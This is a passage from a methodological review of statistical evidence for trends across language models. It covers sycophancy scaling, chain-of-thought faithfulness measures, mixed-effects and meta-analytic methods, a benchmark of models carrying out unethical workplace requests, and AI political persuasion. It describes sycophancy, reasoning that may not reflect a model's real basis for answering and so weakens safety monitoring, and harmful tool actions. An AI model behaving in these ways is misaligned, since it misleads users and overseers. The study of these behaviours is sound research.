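A two-option version has a similar flaw. According to *judging by the cover*, an audit from September 2026, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A classifier using only six such surface features chose the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. It outscored 16 of the 18 models on one public leaderboard, although those models had to answer the questions.

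Language models may not take the shortcut that the flaw makes possible. When the audit removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to the flaw, leaving 476 of 790, the ranking of 14 open models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.915). The flaw also cannot explain the decline reported in 2021 for answers that models wrote themselves. But a new trend in multiple-choice scores could come from larger models getting better at spotting how true answers are worded, and a researcher would need the cleaned version to rule that out.

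### Sycophancy in base models

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that sycophancy rises with model size. They gave each model a user's short biography and view on a disputed question, then asked for the model's own opinion. Larger models chose the user's side more often. The trend appeared in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the amount of RLHF made little difference, with the trend present even at zero steps.

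That last detail was surprising because a base model has only learned to continue text, and nothing in the prompt shows that the assistant in the dialogue will agree with the user. If scale alone produced flattery, developers could not avoid it just by changing how they fine-tune their models.

A 2023 replication used one of the same question sets, about research on language processing, and found almost no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models at any size. Choosing at random would produce agreement with the user 50% of the time. GPT-3's largest model, davinci, agreed 53.7% of the time (interval 51.2% to 56.4%), and a newer base model, davinci-002, agreed 53.5% of the time (51.3% to 55.8%). An OpenAI researcher later ran the test on the base version of GPT-4 and got 56.7%. Two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic, while the earlier text-davinci-001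 was much less so.

Neither of two differences in method caused the disagreement. Perez and colleagues counted how often the flattering answer was the more probable one, while the replication averaged its probability. Switching to the original measure gave very similar results. The replication had also left out the words "I believe the best answer is" before the model's choice. Restoring them moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%.

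The difference between the two developers' base models remains unexplained. One reader suggested that Anthropic's "0 steps" models were not plain base models. In earlier work, Anthropic had trained its models before RLHF to behave as if they had read a long prompt of polite and helpful conversations. This training might well have taught a model to agree with people, but Perez said the study had not used it.

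Results from a third developer's models agree with Anthropic's. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, ran three of the original question sets on PaLM. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, more than scaling from 8 to 62 billion parameters did.

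Base models from two developers became more sycophantic with size, but those from a third did not. The replication therefore shows that the trend is not universal, but it does not show that the original result was a mistake. If these three developers were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of developers whose base models show the trend would run from 9% to 99%.

The PaLM study also offers a possible explanation that has little to do with flattery. A larger model may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. A small model that tends to agree with users might still pick the wrong letter. To separate this ability from the tendency to agree, researchers could ask each model directly which option the user would prefer, then count only the questions for which it identifies that option correctly.

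Later studies of assistants also disagree on the direction of the trend. For example, sycophancy fell with size in the medical tests of Qwen 3, while the Gemini audit found no consistent difference between the larger and smaller tiers. The 2022 result is still cited as a general fact. Young cites it in 2026 for the claim that larger models are more sycophantic, without mentioning the OpenAI results. The 2022 result's main weakness was that all the models came from one developer, Anthropic. Testing more Anthropic models would not have shown whether the trend held for other developers' models.

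### Faithfulness of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers would like to monitor this text, but monitoring it is useful only if the reasoning influences the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a chain of thought and counted how often the answer stayed the same. It treated frequent agreement as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, because the model apparently did not need the text to reach its answer.

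Lanham and colleagues used the same series of Anthropic models as the study of moral self-correction, from 0.81 to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the most faithful reasoning on six of eight tasks, and smaller and larger models did worse. They concluded that models seem to reason faithfully only if they are capable enough but not too capable. A developer who needed trustworthy explanations might then have to choose a weaker model.

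In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the experiment with three families of open models. They could not test the original models because Anthropic had never released the whole series.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Unfaithfulness as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (original study) | 0.81 to 175 | Falls until 13, then rises |
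| Pythia DPO | 0.07 to 2.8 | Falls until 1, then rises |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | Rises |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.08 to 11.3 | No clear trend |

Only Pythia DPO reproduced the full V-shape, and its turning point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. Llama 2 matched the rising half. FLAN-T5 showed an increase only when the researchers added FLAN-UL2, a related model with 20 billion parameters, so that trend depends on one data point. On addition problems, Llama 2 gave its most faithful reasoning at 13 billion, but a V-shape through three sizes can turn only at the middle one, which for Llama 2 is 13 billion.

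The larger problem is that the measure depends on accuracy. If a model answers nearly every question correctly both with and without reasoning, most of its answers must be the same in both cases. The share of unchanged answers is at least the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%. The next table shows this minimum for the accuracies that Lanham and colleagues report for a 175-billion-parameter model.

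| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Smallest possible share of unchanged answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | 78 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 66 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 39 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | 37 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 22 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | 0 |
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | 0 |

On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the model would score as at least 92% unfaithful even if its reasoning described its thinking perfectly. LogiQA and AQuA are the only tasks on which accuracy sets no such minimum, and also the only ones on which the 13-billion-parameter model was not the most faithful.

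Bentham and colleagues found that small, weak models tend to choose the same letter whatever the question says. Their answers stay the same with or without reasoning, which counts as unfaithful. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the answer options, measured how often each model still chose the same letter, and divided the original unfaithfulness score by that rate. The high scores of the small models came down, and the V-shape in Pythia DPO became much shallower.

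After this correction, the R² between unfaithfulness and accuracy rose from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues argue that a measure so closely tied to accuracy is unlikely to capture faithfulness, since a model's stated reasoning does not become less faithful merely because the model gets more answers right.

The correction itself may have created part of that relationship. When four options are shuffled, a model that knows the answer follows it to its new position and repeats its earlier letter only about a quarter of the time, while a model that always picks "A" repeats it every time. The correction divides by this rate, so an uncorrected score of 0.9 becomes 3.6 for the accurate model and stays at 0.9 for the other. The figure of 0.74 therefore overstates how much the original measure tracked accuracy, but the minimum shares in the table show that it did track accuracy at the upper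 end.

One finding still holds in a limited form. Large models often reach the same answer with or without writing out their reasoning, at least on questions that are easy for them. This doesn't show whether the reasoning they do write is faithful, and later studies conflict on how faithfulness relates to size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists two studies that found lower faithfulness in more accurate models and two that found higher faithfulness in larger ones.

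### Why a null result from 12 models is also weak

Model size may still matter despite the many published trends that failed to hold. Young's R² of 0.07 between faithfulness and size in 12 open models is only weak evidence against a trend, even if active parameters are the right measure of size.

An R² of 0.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. To get a confidence interval, statisticians convert r to

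z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. With 12 models the standard error is 1/3, so z is 0.27 plus or minus 0.65. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.36 to 0.73. With only the 11 models of known size, the interval is slightly wider, from −0.39 to 0.75.

| Independent models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.27 |
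|---|---|
| 12 | −0.36 to 0.73 |
| 30 | −0.11 to 0.57 |
| 50 | −0.01 to 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.07 to 0.44 |

Across the 11 models, the fitted slope is a rise in faithfulness of 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in active parameters, with an interval from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 29. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate decline in faithfulness with size, no relationship, or a strong increase. Almost half of all studies with 12 models would fail to find a statistically significant result if the true correlation were 0.6.

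The models activate between 3 and 37 billion parameters, and this narrow range, only about twelvefold, makes a trend even harder to see. If the range were twice as wide on the logarithmic axis, the same slope and scatter would give a correlation of about 0.49 instead of 0.27. A low R² can therefore result from a narrow range of sizes as well as from a weak effect of size.

To support a claim of no relationship, a study has to specify which correlations would be too small to matter, then show that the whole 95% confidence interval lies within that range. If the limit were 0.3 in either direction and the observed correlation were exactly zero, this would take about 44 independent models. It would often take more if some models came from the same family, because those models may not be fully independent.

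Young also concluded that family predicts faithfulness better than size, but the comparison is biased toward family. The 12 models come from nine families, six of which contain only one model. So many groups explain most of the variation automatically, because a group with one member always fits perfectly. Assigning the models to such groups at random would explain about 73% of the variation in faithfulness on average, compared with about 78% for the real families. Family may well matter more than size, but these data cannot establish that.

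Young's result concerns whether models admit the influence of a hint, so it does not refute Lanham and colleagues. Rates on this measure also vary between studies, with DeepSeek-R1 acknowledging hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's study and 39% in an earlier one by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient definition of acknowledgement. This 36-point gap for a single model is larger than most of the differences between models that a trend with size would have to explain.

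### Sorting the failures

These trends failed for three main reasons, and some had more than one.

| Weakness | Where it mattered most | Evidence that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | Inverse scaling | Larger models |
| Single family | Sycophancy in base models, the turn at 13 billion parameters | Other developers' models |
| A measure that tracked something else | Faithfulness, Modus Tollens, multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Simple strategies that score well without the ability in question |

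The cases discussed earlier have similar weaknesses. The threshold for moral self-correction came from one model family with a gap in its range of sizes, and the trend in evaluation awareness depended on the choice of model families and the wording of the probe.

Testing more models helps with the first two weaknesses but not necessarily with the third. If a measure rewards accuracy or a habit of choosing one letter, it will do so in every model family, and a successful replication will make the mistaken trend look more secure. Researchers can often find such a flaw before testing more models by calculating the score of a program that always answers "Yes", training a classifier that never sees the questions, or working out what a model that gets everything right must score.

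## Mixed-effects models for a few families

Researchers need an interval that reflects how few families and models support a trend. A mixed-effects model can provide one in a single regression, and it works well with dozens of families. Most cross-model studies have only three to six families, and standard software then often gives intervals that are much too narrow.

### Building the regression

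The simplest regression fits one line to all the models:

y = α + βx + e.

As before, x is the logarithm of a model's size and e is its individual deviation. The next step gives each family its own level, u:

y = α + u + βx + e.

When a researcher treats the family levels as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its variance, u is a random intercept. Adding a random slope, v, for each family's departure from the average slope β gives the equation used earlier for related models:

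y = α + u + (β + v)x + e.

A regression on individual answers needs two more terms:

y = α + u + (β + v)x + e + q + ε.

The difficulty of an item is q, which all models answering it share, and ε is the chance variation in a single answer. For yes-or-no answers, researchers usually put the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), on the left and drop ε. In the notation of lme4, a common R package, the full regression is

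score ~ size + (1 + size | family) + (1 | model) + (1 | item).

The name after each bar is a group, the 1 gives that group its own level, and "size" gives it its own slope.

### What goes wrong without the model and slope terms

Suppose three families each have five models, evenly spaced over a hundredfold range of sizes, and every model answers 1,000 yes-or-no items. Family slopes vary with a standard deviation of 5 points per tenfold increase in size, and models deviate from their family's line by 6.3 points, as in the earlier examples. The correct standard error of the average slope is 3.7 points.

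| Terms in the regression | Typical standard error reported (points) |
|---|---|
| Family level | 0.6 |
| Family level, model | 2.7 |
| Family level, family slope, model | 3.7 |

If the regression groups answers only by family, it treats all 15,000 as independent evidence about the effect of size. About three in four such studies would find a significant trend even if the average slope were zero. Adding items makes this worse, because the reported error shrinks while the actual error barely changes. Adding a term for each model removes most of the problem, but the interval stays too narrow unless the slope can also vary by family.

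In this balanced design, a regression with the family slope but without the model term gives roughly the right standard error for the average slope, because the family slopes absorb the deviations of individual models. But it makes each family's own slope look far too precise, with a standard error of 1.0 points instead of 4.1.

The item term can widen or narrow the interval. When Mandujano Reyes compared six named models, his first regression had a term for subject but no item term for the individual question. The standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding the item term reduced it to 0.0130, because all the models had answered the same questions and the difficulty of those questions cancels out.

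### Fixed and random family effects

A researcher can also estimate an unrestricted level for each family, called a fixed effect. The slope then depends only on comparisons within families, so a family with one model contributes nothing to it. As with models, fixed effects suit conclusions about the families studied, while random effects suit claims about families in general.

Random intercepts have a cost when families differ in typical size. The estimated slope becomes a mixture of the within-family and between-family slopes, just as it did in the correction for shared ancestry. To separate them, a researcher can replace βx with

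β_W(x − x̄) + β_B x̄,

where x̄ is the average log size in the model's family, β_W is the within-family slope and β_B is the between-family slope.

### Partial pooling and the family with two models

Random effects also change the estimate for each family. The regression moves a family's own slope towards the average, an adjustment called partial pooling. The weight on the family's own slope is

w = σ_v² / (σ_v² + s²),

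where σ_v² is the variance of slopes between families and s is the standard error of this family's slope. The rest of the weight goes to the average.

In the example, the slope of a family with five sizes over a hundredfold range gets a weight of 60%. The slope of a family with two models that differ threefold in size gets 6%, because its standard error is 19 points. If that slope were +30 and the average slope were +5, the pooled estimate for the family would be +6.6.

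Pooling is sensible here because two models provide little evidence of a trend. But a reader who sees the pooled slopes in a table could conclude that the small family follows the general pattern, when that is mostly an assumption of the regression. A line fitted to only two models also passes exactly through both, so they provide no information about scatter within the family, and the regression estimates it from larger families.

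### Six families in *INCLUDE-2.0*

*INCLUDE-2.0* uses a regression to test whether larger models have a smaller accuracy gap between exam questions in their original languages and the same questions in English. The regression gives each model family its own level and slope, and each language and item its own level. It covers 22 open models from six families and includes only questions whose answers do not depend on the region.

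Accuracy rose with model size. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.3. The pooled slopes for the model families ranged from 0.08 for Apertus to 0.57 for Gemma. Four of the six families had only two models, and the regression has no term for individual models, so some of this spread may come from differences between individual models.

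The gap between languages is harder to interpret. The coefficient for its change with model size was 0.079, with an interval from −0.214 to 0.447, where a positive value means that the gap narrows. The paper therefore reports no reliable evidence of narrowing. The printed equation lets families differ in how accuracy changes with size but not in how the gap changes. That omission should make the interval too narrow, but the published interval is far wider than the equation would normally produce from so many answers. This may be partly because the researchers used a fast approximation called variational inference.

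The paper's accuracy table allows a simpler check. Five of its families have at least two sizes from one generation.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Gap in smallest model (points) | Gap in largest model (points) | Narrowing per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8, 70 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Aya Expanse | 8, 32 | 16.5 | 13.0 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
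| Qwen 3 | 8, 14, 32 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 16.3 | 10.1 | 6.6 |

Treating each family's slope as one observation gives an average narrowing of 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.0 and p = 0.02. The p-value is the same on the log-odds scale. This check covers only 12 models and leaves out the smallest ones, so it does not settle the question. When a simple calculation and an elaborate regression give such different results, a researcher should find out why before reporting either.

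### A study with family levels only

In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can learn about invented words from connectives such as "because" and "although". They gave 17 models 8,880 prompts. Their regression for scale has random intercepts for family and prompt template, but no random slope for family and no model term. They tested each model with 12 templates, and the regression treats these results as largely separate evidence about size.

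They found no clear effect of scale, with a coefficient of 0.008 and p = 0.10. The missing terms probably make that p-value too small, so adding them would not reveal a significant trend. However, the coefficient is per billion parameters, which implies a difference of about 11 percentage points between the 0.5-billion and 14-billion models. This estimated effect is large but poorly supported, and the lack of significance is not evidence that scale has no effect.

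### Variances estimated as zero

A regression with all the right terms can still fail when there are few families. The families' fitted slopes always differ somewhat, because individual models scatter around each family's line. The software subtracts the variation expected from this scatter and treats the rest as real differences in slope. If nothing is left, it estimates the slope variance as zero.

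Statistical software reports this as a singular fit. It can also occur when the estimated correlation between family levels and slopes is exactly −1 or 1. With a slope variance of zero, the regression has one shared slope, as it did without v. Mandujano Reyes encountered a similar failure in a simulation with clustered questions, where both variances were estimated at zero and the regression showed none of the clustering he had built into the data.

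The next table varies the number of families in the earlier example, where the true standard deviation of the slopes is 5 points. The last column, which concerns a separate problem, gives the actual false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test that divides the average family slope by its estimated standard error and uses the normal cutoff of 1.96.

| Families | Chance that slope variance is estimated as zero | False-positive rate with the normal cutoff |
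|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 19% |
| 4 | 25% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 11% |
| 10 | 8% | 8% |
| 20 | 2% | 6% |

These figures assume normally distributed slopes and the same sizes in every family. Under those conditions, about 20 families are enough for the normal cutoff to be nearly right. Real studies have unequal families, so they need more. *GYROval* gives somewhat higher false-positive rates for similar numbers of clusters.

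A nonzero variance estimate can still be very imprecise. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) broke down differences in multilingual accuracy among seven models from four providers and attributed 66.7% of the variation on understanding tasks to model identity. Even if the seven models were independent and every other source of variation were known exactly, a 95% interval for that share would run from about 45% to 91%.

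### Corrections for few families

The most common correction replaces the normal cutoff with one from a t distribution, which requires a number of degrees of freedom. Satterthwaite's method estimates it from the uncertainty in the variance:

df = 2V² / Var(V),

where V is the estimated variance of the slope and Var(V) measures how much that estimate would vary between repeated studies. The Kenward-Roger method also enlarges the standard error to allow for uncertainty in the estimated variances. In a balanced study with three families, both should give about two degrees of freedom, and the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 4.30.

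Both methods rely on the estimated variances, so they fail when those estimates are badly wrong. If the software estimates the slope variance as zero in the three-family example (a singular fit), the degrees of freedom jump from 2 to 11 and the standard error drops from 3.7 to about 2.3. The interval then extends about 5 points on either side of the estimate, when it should extend about 16. A singular fit is therefore a reason to distrust the interval, and it does not justify removing the slope term.

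Cluster-robust standard errors avoid estimating separate variances for slopes and models. The researcher fits an ordinary regression, sums each family's residuals weighted by the models' positions on the size axis, and calculates the slope's standard error from how much these family totals vary. This allows any pattern of correlation within a family. But with few families there are few totals, and the residuals are too small because the line was fitted to the same data. With three balanced families and a separate intercept for each, the uncorrected variance is a third too small.

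Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of families, fixes this in the balanced case. With a cutoff from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, the result is identical to a t-test on the family slopes, which anyone can do from a short table. The equivalence also shows that three families provide only three observations, even with a sophisticated method. When families differ greatly in size, the correction is no longer exact.

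In 2008, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed using the wild cluster bootstrap when there are few clusters, which here are model families. The researcher first fits the regression with the slope set to zero. To make each artificial data set, the researcher tosses a coin for each family to choose whether to reverse the signs of all its residuals, then adds the residuals to the fitted values. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose t statistic is at least as extreme as the one from the real data.

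Reversing the signs of all of a family's residuals together preserves the correlation within the family. However, G families allow only 2^G patterns of signs, and reversing every family leaves the size of the statistic unchanged. The smallest informative p-value is therefore the same as for the sign test, 0.25 with three families. A family that contains most of the models can also dominate every artificial data set.

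### Bayesian priors and HiBayES

A Bayesian regression avoids variance estimates of exactly zero. The researcher specifies a prior, a distribution of plausible values for the spread between families, and the analysis averages over those values, weighting them by how well they fit the data. Three families provide little information about the spread, so the result can depend heavily on the prior.

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES is a framework and software package for this kind of regression. Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate it on one model's answers in two domains, which were 47% correct in coding and 84% correct in reasoning. They give the spread between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. That prior puts a 95% probability on a standard deviation below about 0.2, or roughly 5 percentage points for scores near 50%, although the two observed domains are 37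 points apart.

A sensitivity check refits the regression with other priors. We can do a rough version here by treating the two domain scores as exact and letting the data alone determine their average. The most probable standard deviation between domains is then 0.35 with the published prior and 0.92 with a prior ten times as wide. The choice of prior hardly affects the estimates for coding and reasoning, which are based on 1,257 and 6,768 answers, but it would matter greatly for a claim about an untested domain.

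The same issue arises when Luettgau and colleagues compare GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their regression treats the two models as draws from a population of models and uses the same narrow prior for the spread between them. Two models are too few to check whether that prior is reasonable. They do recommend prior predictive checks, in which the researcher simulates data from the prior to see whether the results look plausible. They also mention model families as a possible further level, but their examples do not include one.

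Luettgau and colleagues also recommend the framework for small data sets, because one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Partial pooling helps when each model has few answers, since related tasks provide information about one another. It doesn't make up for having too few models to support a claim about models in general.

One of their rules for comparing models would be misleading with few families. If one model's interval lies entirely inside another's, they conclude that the two perform equally well. But an interval from 10% to 60% contains one from 30% to 40% mainly because it is wide. With three families, wide intervals are normal, so the rule would often lead them to call two models equal when there is too little data to tell.

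### *Lumen-bench* and the choice of population

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models carry out unethical workplace requests when they have tools such as file deletion and candidate filtering. They ran 108 scenarios in five languages on 30 models from nine providers, totaling 194,400 trials. They used a logistic regression to compare a system prompt that asks for ethical care with a neutral one. The regression has a separate fixed intercept for each model, and the standard errors are clustered by model.

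The neutral prompt multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.47, with an interval from 6.54 to 20.10. Bonás and colleagues call their intervals approximate because the regression has only 27 clusters. They had to leave out Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which never took a harmful action, because a fixed effect for such a model has no finite estimate. The odds ratio therefore describes only models that took a harmful action at least once. With random intercepts, the researchers could have kept all 30 models.

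Clustering by model does not account for shared providers. The 27 models come from eight providers, and Alibaba and OpenAI supply 14 of them. The prompt's effect would remain even after a severe correction. If the standard error doubled and the cutoff came from a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, the interval would run from about 3 to 44.

The smaller effect of language would not survive even a mild correction for the small number of providers. The regression gives an odds ratio of 1.46 for Spanish compared with English, with p = 0.037. Using 26 degrees of freedom raises the p-value to about 0.046, and using seven, for eight providers, raises it to about 0.07 even if the standard error stays the same. Bonás and colleagues base their claims about language on a separate test with one paired difference per model, but that test also treats the models as independent, including eight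 from Alibaba.

Every one of these analyses has to decide which groups stand in for a wider population:

| Study | Treated as a sample | Treated as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandujano Reyes | 1,497 questions in 14 subjects | 6 models |
| Luettgau and colleagues, two-model example | 2 models, with domains and subdomains inside them | No group |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | 6 families, languages, questions | Original language or English |
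| Brubaker and colleagues | Families, 12 prompt templates | Types of connective |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues | 7 models, languages | Benchmarks |
| Bonás and colleagues | 27 models | Languages, system prompts, types of request |

Treating a group as a sample does not make it representative. Bonás and colleagues can reasonably generalize to models similar to their 27, but their intervals don't measure how much the result would change with another set of scenarios.

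## Meta-analysis of models and families

A mixed-effects regression works best with every model's individual answers, which other researchers often cannot get. Meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, needs only an estimate and a standard error from each study. In cross-model research, researchers can treat each model as a small study of the behaviour, or each family as a small study of the effect of model size, with the family's slope as the estimate.

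### The random-effects formula

Suppose there are k studies, and study i gives an estimate y_i with standard error s_i. A random-effects meta-analysis lets the true values differ between studies:

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i.

Here μ is the average true value, u_i is study i's departure from it, and e_i is sampling error with variance s_i². The departures have variance τ², the between-study variance. If each study is one model, τ² is the variance between models, which extra items cannot reduce.

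Each estimate gets the weight

w_i = 1 / (τ² + s_i²),

and the combined estimate is m = Σw_i y_i / Σw_i, with a standard error of 1/√Σw_i. More items make s_i smaller, but a model's weight can never exceed 1/τ². If τ is 1 point, a model with a standard error of 0.5 gets four times the weight of a model with a standard error of 2. With τ at zero it would get 16 times the weight.

When there are few studies, the estimate of τ² can be zero, as in a mixed-effects regression. Meta-regression replaces μ with α + βx_i, where x_i is the logarithm of a model's size and β is the slope. τ² is then the variance that size does not explain.

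The normal cutoff of 1.96 again makes the 95% interval too narrow. The Hartung-Knapp correction multiplies the variance of m by

q = Σw_i(y_i − m)² / (k − 1)

and takes the cutoff from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For five studies, the cutoff is 2.78. If all the standard errors are equal, the result is the ordinary t interval for k numbers. When the estimates happen to agree closely, q can fall well below 1 and make the interval narrower, so many analysts do not let it go below 1.

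A prediction interval for a new study also includes the variation between studies:

m ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of m.

### 24 models and 720 political messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, used meta-regression to estimate how a model's persuasiveness changes with its size. They tested 22 open models from five families (Pythia, Qwen 1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon), with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. To keep post-training constant, they fine-tuned all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and responses. They also tested two closed models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

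Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, for a total of 720 messages. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these messages, a message by a person, or nothing. Participants then rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. A message's effect is the difference between its readers' average rating and that of the control group, after adjustment for party, ideology and political knowledge.

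The meta-regression combined these 720 effects. All messages on one issue share a control group, so an unusually hostile control group would make every message on that issue look persuasive. The researchers allowed for this by modeling the errors in those effects as correlated. They assigned about 2,400 readers to each closed model but only about 350 to each of the 14 smallest models. The formula gives the better-measured models more weight, up to the limit set by τ².

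A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points (interval 4.07 to 7.48). The slope was 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count (interval 0.65 to 1.87), or 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size (interval 1.5 to 4.3).

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages | 3.42 |
| Issues | 2.32 |
| Models, after accounting for size | 0.98 |
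| Slope, between issues | 0.87 |

Models of equal size differed by only about a point, much less than individual messages or issues did. The value in the last row affects how far the slope generalizes. The published interval, 0.65 to 1.87, is for the average slope over issues of this kind. For a single new issue, the prediction interval runs from about −0.8 to 3.4, so larger models might not be more persuasive on some issues.

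Hackenburg and colleagues found that the slope remained when they gave each family its own level of persuasiveness, so differences in level between families do not explain it. However, that regression uses one slope for all families, so it does not show whether persuasiveness rises with size within each family. The conclusion also held when they removed the smallest model, which often wrote incoherent text, and when they raised the assumed size of the closed models from 300 billion parameters to more than a trillion.

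### How firm was the predicted ceiling?

A straight line against log size means diminishing returns, because each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many parameters, but the line never levels off. The forecast that persuasiveness would soon level off came from other parts of the study.

A direct comparison of models suggests that the curve flattens. The fitted line predicts that a 300-billion-parameter model would be 4.7 points more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter one, but neither closed model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. Adding quadratic and cubic terms for log size did not significantly improve the fit, but with only 24 models, this test had little power.

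The journal version by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, added a comparison of five curves. The next table shows how far each curve's AIC is from the best AIC, and the curve's average error when predicting a model left out of the fit.

| Curve | AIC above the best | Error for an omitted model |
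|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Straight line against log size | 9.4 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off, has the lowest AIC. But the AIC is calculated from individual participants' ratings, so its unit of evidence is the participant, even though the curve is fitted through 24 models. The error for omitted models correctly uses the model as the unit. By that measure the first four curves are nearly tied, but their forecasts differ. The log-logistic curve implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while a power law implies a gain of perhaps 5 points.

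The researchers also scored each message from 0 to 3 for task completion, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models averaging 2 or less were not persuasive. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. Both closed models had the maximum score, so making them larger could not raise it.

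This adjustment does not show that size has no effect. If larger models persuade better because they write more coherently, holding coherence constant removes a real effect of size. Task completion was also not randomly assigned, so it may be a proxy for something unmeasured. In the 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that scaling seems to help only to the extent it improves task completion. In the journal version, they called task completion a potential mediator and advised readers to hold that inference "lightly".

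### From single messages to conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that single messages from models not trained to persuade have a maximum effect of about 12 points. They warned that conversations might have stronger effects, then tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

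Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute (interval 1.07 to 2.13). The increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, and 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways.

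The earlier slope of 1.26 uses a different unit, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.83 for conversations. Within Qwen 1.5 and Llama 3, the amount of training text hardly changes with model size, so ten times the parameters means roughly ten times the compute. The earlier slope therefore converts to roughly 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is more than 1.83, although the intervals overlap. The paper suggests that conversations may benefit more from scale than single messages, but these slopes do not support that. The earlier study's slope may be steeper because it included much smaller models that could barely write.

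Post-training made a larger difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that are probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second model, trained to predict persuasion, chose among its possible replies. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) lists as a key finding that size "isn't the main driver".

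A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with people, including world-champion debaters. The models moved opinion by 13 to 14 points, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters, or 9.7 after coaching. The advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the models to replies of human length and speed.

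| Format | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Single message, predicted ceiling | about 12 |
| Single message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 | about 7 |
| Conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o | 11.8 |
| Conversation, newer models | 13 to 14 |
| Conversation, newer models at human length and speed | about 10 |
| Conversation, estimated best combination of model, prompt and training | 15.9 |

AI persuasion therefore passed 12 points, but in conversations. For single messages, the forecast still looks reasonable, since GPT-4.5 did no better than the smaller GPT-4o and both stayed far below the ceiling. These comparisons are loose because the studies used different countries, issues and control groups. The 2026 experiment also did not estimate how persuasion changes with model size, so it cannot show whether larger models would be more persuasive.

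### Five slopes for safety probes

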